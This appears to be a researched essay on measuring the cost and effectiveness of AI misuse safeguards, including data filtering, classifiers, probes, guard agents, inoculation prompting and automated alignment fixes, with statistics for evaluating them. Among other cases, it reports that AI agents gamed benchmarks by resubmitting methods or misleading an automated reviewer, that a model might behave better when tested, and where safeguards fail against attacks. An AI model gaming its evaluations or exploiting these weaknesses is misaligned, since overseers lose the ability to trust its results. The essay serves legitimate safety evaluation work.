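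CAST could score a safety measure only because it had past accidents to score it against. As accidents became rarer, it turned to nonfatal incidents. NHTSA had tens of thousands of deaths a year to work with, enough to detect a 12% effect from a steering column. AI developers can also measure ordinary accidents and petty misuse, which are frequent. Chatbots give wrong answers and users talk them into breaking their rules, and a developer can check whether a new filter changes how often this happens. But developers have no list of past cases for the worst harms, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a misaligned model that escapes control. They have to hope that mild failures share their causes with catastrophic ones. GAO raised the same doubt about aviation, warning that the causes of past accidents may not predict future ones.

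US aviation gets honest incident data by protecting pilots from punishment when they report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report anonymously to a system that NASA runs independently of the regulator. The system collects thousands of reports a month. In one case that Clearfield and Tilcsik recount, a crew reported that a late change of runway had forced them into too steep a descent, and the FAA changed the procedure. Ontario's hospitals had the opposite incentive because their scores were public, and they reported near-perfect compliance, from which researchers could learn very little.

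However, reports only help if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. US accident investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around the same airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021.

AI only partly meets this condition. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, Higgins compares AI companies to the early aviation industry, in which each firm worked on safety separately and mostly after something had gone wrong. He proposes a shared body modelled on CAST and a button in every AI product for reporting unsafe results. The European Union and California have since begun to require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities. These requirements resemble accident investigation more than a confidential channel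 for near misses, which would need protection for those who report. Even good reporting would miss one kind of failure. As the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky has pointed out, a misaligned model might behave better because it is being tested, which a crash-test car can't do.

Some American cars offered lap belts in 1956, but states did not begin requiring people to wear them until the mid-1980s. CAST had ten years to make its corrections. AI developers can sometimes act faster. A company that runs its model on its own servers can install a new filter for every user within a day, while a new car technology takes decades to spread through the fleet. The company can't do the same for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

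But the time available also depends on how long a measurement stays accurate. When NHTSA re-evaluated seat belts, air bags and stability control years later, it found that they worked about as well as before. The physics of car crashes doesn't change, and nobody is trying to defeat the seat belt. AI companies, however, replace their models every few months, and some of the people their safeguards are meant to stop will change tactics in response. A developer may measure a filter's miss rate correctly in spring, but the figure may no longer apply by autumn because both the model and the attacks have changed.

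## AI safeguards whose cost and effect have been measured

Few AI safeguards have published figures for both cost and effect. Among the best documented, some change a model's training data, others check its inputs and outputs while people use it, and the newest are repairs that other AI systems have devised.

### What makes a safeguard cheap and testable

A safeguard's overhead is the computation, delay and staff time it adds and the legitimate use it blocks. A safeguard that works through training can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Overhead may be low in one of these respects and high in another. For example, in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) cut the average success rate of six attacks to 1.6% with negligible extra computation, but their models complied with only 88.5% of harmless test prompts.

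To test a safeguard alone, researchers need a definition of the failure it should prevent, precise enough for two people to agree on whether the failure has happened. They also need a test set of dangerous and harmless cases that were not used to build the safeguard, and a way to remove the safeguard while leaving everything else the same, which is called ablation. NHTSA's before-and-after comparisons of car models came close to ablation. AI developers can often do better, because they can train the same model with and without a safeguard or replay the same queries with a filter on and off. A company's general caution meets none of these conditions, though it may prevent more harm than any filter.

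### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Developers train language models on hundreds of millions of documents, and a small share of these contain knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. One safeguard is to remove those documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, some on the full collection and some on filtered versions. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by commercial standards.

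The filter first searches each document for terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass. A small language model then examines the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous. This second step used about 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. A stricter version skips the second step and drops every document that the keyword search flags, which uses even less computation but discards over 8% of the collection, including much harmless biology.

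O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons research but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on this exam, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

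The more important result is that the filtered models resisted retraining. When anyone can download a model, anyone can retrain it, and this usually undoes a developer's safeguards within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text related to the removed material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training could withstand. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, so O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 is a lot. They think finding good material to retrain on may be the greater obstacle. The research dataset they used contains nothing especially dangerous, yet it was part of a project that cost over $200,000.

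The exam measures only recall, and a weapon-maker would need more than that. The models were far weaker than commercial ones, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

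They also tried adding false biology to the training data, expecting this to strengthen the filter. It gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' exam scores.

### Joining filtering to circuit breaking

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, which means filtering gave little protection in this test.

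They then added circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful material. Developers apply it after the main training, and it is meant to leave the model's handling of harmless text unchanged. Models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when they were given the answer. But retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a weakness that filtering doesn't have.

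Combining the filter with circuit breaking worked better than either safeguard alone against one type of prompt attack and against attacks on the model's internal activity. On the questions with supplied answers, the improvement came from circuit breaking, which also worked without the filter. The filter provided most of the protection against retraining, and circuit breaking added little if anything. One attack that combined two approaches defeated every version, including the one with both safeguards.

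Much of the benefit therefore comes from each safeguard blocking a route that the other leaves open. Suppose two routes each carry half the risk, and each safeguard stops 90% of the risk on its own route and none on the other. Either one alone leaves 55% of the risk, and the two together leave 10%. The multiplication rule gives about 30%, so a well-chosen pair can leave less risk than the rule predicts. The pair doesn't help on routes that neither safeguard covers, such as the one the combined attack used.

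### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also check every conversation with a classifier, usually a smaller model that scores text for harmfulness and stops the reply if the score is too high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the reply as the model produced it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what is permitted and forbidden, so it could update the system by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

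The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of the queries in ordinary traffic. At a million queries a day, that would be 3,800 refusals, nearly all of them presumably to people with harmless questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both the added computation and the refusals. They first replaced the separate request and reply classifiers with one that judges the reply in the context of the request. This was more accurate but used 50% more computation than their version of the older system. They then added a first check that used less computation, so that the main classifier ran only on suspicious conversations, and finally reduced the computation needed for the first check. The finished system needed 3.5% of the computation that the older one used for checking. If the older system's overhead was still 23%, the new one would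 add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

To measure the effect, Anthropic paid people to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older system, or 0.019 per thousand. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the new system, or 0.005 per thousand, after about 1,700 hours of work. No attack got the new system to answer all eight questions.

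The comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on very few successes. If the new system were as vulnerable as the old one, testers would have had three or four successes on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for improvement is stronger with the two intermediate versions included. Across all three newer systems, testers found eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between rounds, which could have affected how hard testers tried.

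The refusal figure is more reliable. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic in "shadow" mode, in which a classifier records what it would have blocked without blocking it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.036% for the previous version, which cost eight times as much to run. The cost reduction may therefore have come with slightly more false alarms.

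The tests cover one family of weapons, and the success rate was measured only on the testers Anthropic recruited. Expert testers outside the payment scheme, using automated tools and much effort, found attacks on the intermediate two-stage system that worked across the target questions, whereas testers in the scheme had found none that worked across them in comparable detail. A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring against someone who can make hundreds of thousands of attempts.

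### Probes that read a model's internal activity

The first check in Anthropic's finished system is a probe. For each token of text, a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which represent the text so far. A probe is a small formula trained to detect dangerous conversations from these numbers. Because the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

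The most detailed public test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The test set therefore included harmless security questions as well as ordinary traffic. It also included attacks in several forms that differed from the training examples.

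Prompt length alone made a standard probe useless. The probe averaged its readings over the whole prompt and missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, where a few harmful lines may sit among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. Kramár and colleagues changed the formula to look for the most suspicious short stretch, which cut the miss rate to 3%. One variant of the same idea missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, a problem that measuring only the miss rate would not have revealed.

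The chosen probe had an overall error of 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on each prompt, had an error of 2.0% but cost over 10,000 times as much. The overall error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is sensible for a product with a huge number of users, because dangerous requests are rare, but it hides some high miss rates. The probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

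Google has since used these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. The study covers only what users type, not what the model writes back. Its main results come from a single kind of misuse, and the error bars are wide enough that several designs may be equally good. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt. A probe depends on the activations of one model, so a developer has to train and test it again for each new model.

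### How cascades save money

A cascade is an arrangement in which a cheap check decides when an expensive one runs. The keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* does this for documents, and both Anthropic and Google do it for conversations. If the first check costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first passes a share e of cases on to the second, then

average cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first check was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second check costs 1 unit, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for over three-quarters of that. Anthropic then replaced the first check with a probe, which costs almost nothing and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This cut the average cost to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of what it had been.

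In a simple cascade, a dangerous request has to get past only one check, because anything that the first check passes never reaches the second. The miss rates therefore do not multiply as they would in a layered defence. If the first check misses 2% of dangerous requests and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the cascade misses 2% + (98% × 5%), or 6.9%. The second check alone, used on every request, would miss about 5%. The cascade costs less to run than using the second check on everything, and it raises fewer false alarms because it blocks a harmless request only if both checks flag it.

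Better designs recover some of the lost accuracy by using the probe's score for more than the decision to escalate. Anthropic's system averages it with the second classifier's score, giving the two nearly equal weight. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's score alone when it is very high or very low, and call a language model for the cases in between. One such cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and had a lower error, though the error bars overlap.

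Cascades matter even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and may need checking at each one. *S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent acts as a guard. It can check the user's instructions and the first agent's memory, plan, choice of tool, use of that tool, and the tool's result. Running every check at every step would be slow and expensive, so the system first selects the checks that apply to the current stage, then uses simple rules to discard unnecessary ones. It calls the guard only if any checks remain.

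Xiao and colleagues switched the rules off to measure their effect. The guard ran between 25 and 37 times per task on average without the rules, depending on the type of risk, and between 10 and 16 times with them. The attack success rate was 0% in all six risk categories either way, so the test detected no loss of safety from running the guard less often. In one category, the share of tasks that the agent finished safely fell from 100% to 97.8%.

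The perfect score calls for caution because Xiao and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves, and they acknowledge that some of the safety rules closely fit the benchmark's risks and may do worse on unfamiliar ones. They counted calls to the guard but did not report running time, so the delay for a user is unknown.

### One-line changes to training prompts

Some safeguards need no extra computation when the model is in use. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job, can teach it more than the developer intended. For example, models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code also started giving hostile answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

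To reduce an unwanted trait that a model learns during fine-tuning, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a one-sentence instruction asking for that trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples. When they tested the finished model without the instruction, the trait was much weaker than in a model trained without the instruction.

A harmless experiment shows why this might work. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, the finished model often wrote in capitals but answered in English. Training changes a model to make the examples less surprising. If the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training puts less pressure on the model to use Spanish in general. In the same way, an instruction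 to be evil accounts for the insecure code, so training puts less pressure on the model to become hostile everywhere else.

The sentence about malice sharply reduced emergent misalignment on three sets of training data. The models still learned the narrow task and did about as well as other fine-tuned models on instruction-following tests. Tan and colleagues also tried a placebo, a sentence worded much like an effective one but with no mention of the bad behaviour. It had no protective effect, which is good evidence that the meaning of the instruction matters.

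The method needs no new data and no change to the training procedure, so it's probably the cheapest safeguard here. But it can have side effects. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model worse at learning to write in capitals, though this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

How well inoculation prompting works depends on the wording of the instruction. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour remains afterwards. Developers can therefore screen candidate instructions cheaply before they train anything. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in its experiments on emergent misalignment the instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, possibly because the models refused to comply. The researchers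 had to generate ten rewordings to find a stronger instruction. If refusals are the cause, training models to refuse makes inoculation prompting less effective, and testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal this.

Inoculation also suppresses a trait without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring the misalignment back, including one that never appeared in training and did not directly ask for misaligned behavior. The developer also has to know which trait to name, which is easy for a fault already seen in earlier models but much harder for one that nobody has seen.

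### Fixes found by automated researchers

An AI system can search for better versions of a safeguard if each version takes few resources to test and has a clear score. Kramár and colleagues did this on a small scale with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed about half the gap between the starting design's error and the lowest achievable error.

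In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave more of the work to AI agents. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five agents, each team working on one of ten faults in small open models. These included deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and posted the result where the others could build on it. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

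Each fault had three to five benchmarks, which are standard test sets with a score. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n shares. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

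For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and to automated audits, in which an AI system tests the model through simulated conversations. Using several benchmarks was essential, because agents that worked on only one found methods that did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because the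 scores are noisy, the highest one is partly due to luck.

The total costs are also closer than the hourly rates. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding processors, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. For similar money, the agents deliver a method they have already tested many times.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it had raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because it was optimizing for this particular audit.

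A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

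All of this depends on a good benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, and a method could damage abilities they did not measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem with research that has no clear score. Automated researchers could produce work that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would then trust a model they had failed to make safe. Chen and colleagues chose faults where this danger is smaller, so their success is weak evidence about the faults where it is greatest.

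### Costs and effects side by side

| Safeguard | Cost | Measured effect | Untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | About 0.83% of training computation for the second step; up to 9% of documents lost | Chance-level scores on one version of the biology exam; withstood 10,000 steps of retraining | Large commercial models; whole tasks in place of exam questions |
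| Classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | 3.5% of the older system's checking cost; 0.05% of queries refused | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Harms other than the four weapon types |
| Probes (Kramár and colleagues) | Under 1/10,000 of the cost of a language model classifier | 2.6% weighted error; missed 2% to 42% of attacks, depending on type | The model's replies |
| Guard agent with rules (Xiao and colleagues) | 10 to 16 guard calls per task, down from 25 to 37 | 0% attack success in six risk categories | Risks that the rules do not anticipate; delay |
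| Inoculation prompting (Tan and colleagues) | One instruction added to training examples | Much less emergent misalignment on three datasets | Traits that nobody has thought to name |
| Automated fixes (Chen and colleagues) | About $4 per agent per hour, plus processors | Better scores on an unseen benchmark for all ten faults | Faults without a benchmark; extensive later training |

The table reports effects in six different units, so readers can't rank the safeguards or multiply the figures to calculate the risk that would remain with all of them installed. Comparing them would require testing them on the same model against the same dangers, as O'Brien and colleagues did for filtering and circuit breaking.

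The cost column also leaves out the cost of testing. The probe and classifier that Anthropic now uses add very little to the cost of a conversation, but finding a single vulnerability in them took about 1,700 hours of skilled work. A developer who releases a new model every few months would have to pay for much of that testing each time.

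## Measuring what one safeguard adds

Ablation is the most direct way to measure a safeguard's marginal safety gain, but researchers usually do it for only one or two safeguards at a time. A developer who already runs nine safeguards needs to know how much a tenth would add, which can be very different from what it achieves alone.

### Order effects and Shapley values

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get harmful output from a chatbot, and repeat them with each combination of two safeguards, A and B.

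| Safeguards installed | Harmful outputs per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| A only | 40 |
| B only | 50 |
| A and B | 30 |

If the developer installs A first, it removes 60 harmful outputs. If B is already running, A removes only 20, because B has already stopped many of the same attempts. B removes 50 if it is installed first and 10 if A is already running. The right figure depends on the decision. A developer who has both safeguards and wants to save money by switching off B should use 10, the figure from ablating the full system. A developer who has neither and can afford only one should compare 60 with 50.

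If A and B failed independently, A would let through 40 of the 100 harmful outputs and B would let through half of those, leaving 20. Together they actually let through 30, and the extra 10 measure the overlap in their failures. B misses 30 of the 40 outputs that A misses, or 75%, but only half of all harmful outputs.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to divide a joint result fairly among the people who produced it, and it works for safeguards too. A safeguard's Shapley value is its average gain over all the orders in which the developer could have installed the set:

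Shapley value = sum over all n! orders of (risk just before adding the safeguard − risk just after) / n!

Averaged over the two possible orders, A's value is (60 + 20) / 2 = 40 and B's is (50 + 10) / 2 = 30. Together they make 70, the whole fall from 100 to 30. The gains from adding each safeguard first sum to 110, and the gains from adding each one last sum to 30, so neither sum matches the true total. In Kahane's example of head-on crashes, the same averaging would raise the number of lives attributed to air bags from 129 to about 189.

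Shapley values are useful for sharing out credit or a budget, but they don't predict what happens when somebody removes a safeguard. Removing A from the full system adds 20 harmful outputs, not 40. Calculating Shapley values exactly for ten safeguards also means testing 1,024 combinations, whereas ablating the safeguards one at a time takes only 11 tests. A developer can estimate Shapley values with fewer tests by using a random sample of the orders in which safeguards could be added.

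Removing one safeguard at a time to measure what it adds can mislead when two safeguards do the same job. If a company runs two identical filters, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear useless. A manager who then removed both would lose all the protection they gave. To avoid this, the manager can remove one filter and repeat the test before deciding whether to remove the other.

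The same comparison on harmless requests shows how many more of them are blocked when B is added. Suppose A alone blocks 1% of harmless requests and A and B together block 1.5%. If a service receives a million requests and 100 of them are dangerous attempts like those in the test, adding B cuts the harmful outputs from four to three and blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests. Blocking that many may be justified to prevent one usable method for making a nerve agent, but not to prevent one insulting poem.

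GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers publish false alarm rates alongside their other results. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms. The arithmetic above supports separate reporting, because a gain measured with one set of safeguards may not hold with another.

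### Why small gains are hard to detect

If a system fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures, which is roughly 3/n. A system that never fails in 1,000 attempts could therefore still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, it could fail about 3,000 times a year if it faced a million such attempts.

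Showing that one version is safer than another takes far more attempts. If the failure rates are p₁ without the safeguard and p₂ with it, the number of attempts needed in each arm of the test is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Testers need about 35,000 attempts in each arm to tell a failure rate of 1.0% from one of 0.8%. If the safeguard halved the rate to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 in each arm.

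This is a problem for anyone who wants to build safety from many modest measures. Testing ten safeguards that each remove 20% of the remaining risk would take 700,000 attempts even if each test needed only as many as detecting a drop from 1.0% to 0.8%. Later tests need more, because each safeguard that works lowers the failure rate. Once the rate is down to 0.2%, detecting another 20% cut takes about 176,000 attempts in each arm. Tests that large are feasible with automated attacks but mostly not with skilled people.

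These figures also assume the attempts are independent. If ten testers make 100 attempts each, each will tend to reuse the same tricks. Even a correlation of 0.05 between attempts by the same person means the 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 170 independent ones.

If a developer tests 20 useless safeguards at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference. Small tests also exaggerate the gains of useful safeguards that pass, because a modest effect reaches significance in a small test only when chance makes it look larger than it is. A developer who adds up the published gains of every safeguard that passed will therefore overestimate their combined benefit.

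### Getting more from each attempt

Pairing the attempts, by running each one with and without the added safeguard, helps most. In the example with A and B, adding B reduced the harmful outputs from 40 to 30. If testers used two separate batches of 1,000 attempts, a gap at least that large would appear about 22% of the time even if B did nothing. But if they replayed the same 1,000 attempts, and B stopped ten that had got past A without letting any new ones through, a result that one-sided would occur by chance only about one time in 500. If the added safeguard again let no new ones through, testers could distinguish a harmful output rate of 1.0% from 0.8% with about 4,000 attempts, each run both ways.

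However, language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some attempts will change from success to failure by chance. Testers can reduce this noise by keeping the model's random choices the same or by running a filter on stored replies. Otherwise, pairing may help little. A paired test also assumes that the attacker would send the same messages with or without the safeguard, but a real person whose request is blocked will probably try something else.

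Testing on harder cases takes fewer attempts because failures are more common among them. If 30% of a difficult set gets through without the safeguard and 24% with it, the safeguard still cuts successful attacks by a fifth, but about 860 attempts in each arm are enough to detect this. To apply the result to ordinary attacks, testers have to assume that the safeguard stops the same share of those that would otherwise succeed, which may be false if the difficult attacks are of an unusual kind. If testers pick prompts that succeeded once against the old system, some will have succeeded by luck and would fail on a second try even without the safeguard. Testers therefore have to run the chosen prompts again on the old system as well as on the new one.

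Graded outcomes capture differences that a count of successes misses. Testers may beat a chatbot's safeguards every time, but if they need ten hours with a new filter and two without it, the filter adds eight hours of work. A grader can also score each reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful it would be to an attacker. Averaging those scores treats ten replies scored 0.1 as being as bad as one scored 1.0. That is probably wrong for a weapon recipe, since ten vague answers may be useless.

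A developer can also look for problems that a safeguard misses in real use. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen to a second review. If reviewers found 12 problems in such a sample, the screen would have missed about 240 in total, and more if the reviewers missed some too. Random sampling doesn't depend on testers guessing what attackers will do, but it works poorly for very rare dangers because the sample will probably contain none.

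### Safety scores that track capability

Developers often cite a new model's higher score on a safety benchmark as evidence of progress. This comparison mixes the effect of a safeguard with the effect of a more capable model. Suppose last year's model scored 70 and this year's scores 85 with a new safeguard. If this year's model scores 82 with the safeguard off, the safeguard added 3 points, not 15.

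Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how closely safety scores follow general ability. The title is their term for presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. As a capability score, they used the single weighted combination of these scores that best separates the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

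MT-Bench, in which an AI model judges answers in conversations, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, the correlation was 62.1%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both measure which answers people like, and people like clever answers, so the result is less surprising than the label "alignment benchmark" suggests. But anyone who used these scores as evidence of safety would mostly have been relying on a measure of capability.

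A benchmark can still have value if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really cause fewer accidents, but that improvement would probably have come without any safety work. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since random scores would have no correlation with capability.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that greater capability can make a model less safe. GPT-5 writes better than GPT-2, but it could also help design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

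*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared scores on safety benchmarks for AI agents with how about 20 models behaved in separate tests. General capability correlated at +0.60 with task success and at −0.44 with the measure of misaligned behaviour. After an adjustment for capability, scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, correlated at +0.72 with jailbreak results but at only +0.13 with misalignment results. With so few models the margins of error are wide, but the pattern suggests that a good score against one danger may reveal little about another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that safety training has reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

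Testing the same model with and without a safeguard prevents differences in capability from being mistaken for the safeguard's effect, unless the safeguard itself changes capability. The comparison can still mislead if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

### From test scores to real risk

A safeguard that cuts harmful outputs from 40 to 30 per 1,000 attempts may prevent a quarter of the harm, nearly all of it, or none, depending on who the attackers are. Some give up after an hour, some will try for months, and some could have found the same information in a library. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should measure "uplift", the marginal increase in a person's ability to cause harm, and not rely on tests of the model alone.

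The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, recommends five steps for developers. They should first state what their safeguards must prevent and which actors they must stop. Next they should list the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working. They should then gather evidence, with outside testers producing or reviewing some of it, and plan regular retesting. Finally, they should decide whether all this is enough and write down why. The steps are sensible, but a developer could follow all five and still not know how much risk a given amount of testing time corresponds to.

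Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) offer one way to work this out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose chatbot could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Paid testers, called a red team, then try to evade the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each tester has got useful answers to after each hour of trying. The developer feeds the resulting curve of success over time into a risk model.

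The model compares three worlds: one without the chatbot, one with an unguarded chatbot, and one with a guarded chatbot. In each of them

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time such people are willing to spend. The safeguards affect only p(t). If r requests would take time r/Q with an unguarded chatbot, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r), then

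p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker is as likely to succeed as before but has to work longer. The uplift from the guarded chatbot is the risk with the chatbot available minus the risk without it.

Suppose five people make an attempt each year, and four of them will spend one month on it while the other will spend six.

| | Chance of success after one month | Chance after six months | Expected successes per year |
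|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Unguarded chatbot | 1% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Guarded chatbot | 0% | 3% | 0.03 |

The unguarded chatbot adds 0.13 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.02, so the safeguards remove about 85% of the added risk. This method measures very different safeguards in the same unit. Clymer and colleagues point out that the model can also account for measures outside the AI system, such as better hospitals, which would lower D.

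Measuring safeguards by the time they add to an attacker's project also shows that a safeguard can be worth more when others are already in place. Suppose an attacker will spend at most 12 weeks on a project that takes eight with an unguarded chatbot, and two safeguards each add three weeks. With either one alone, the project takes 11 weeks and the attacker finishes it, but with both it takes 14 and the attacker gives up. The first safeguard the developer adds therefore prevents no harm until the second is added, and then the harm is prevented entirely. When safeguards overlap, the second adds less than it would alone, and a developer can't know which effect to expect without testing the combination.

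The institute acknowledges in a companion article, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, that testing everything together is often impractical. Account bans, for instance, would keep interrupting the testers. Clymer and colleagues propose letting the testers continue, telling them whenever the system would have banned them, and adding a time penalty. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. Adding the times could miss an attack that beats both safeguards at once, such as buying a verified account that comes with a working jailbreak.

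The imaginary developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix any rise in risk within a month. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden spread of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, because novices need time to carry out a project even with the AI's full help. The argument fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

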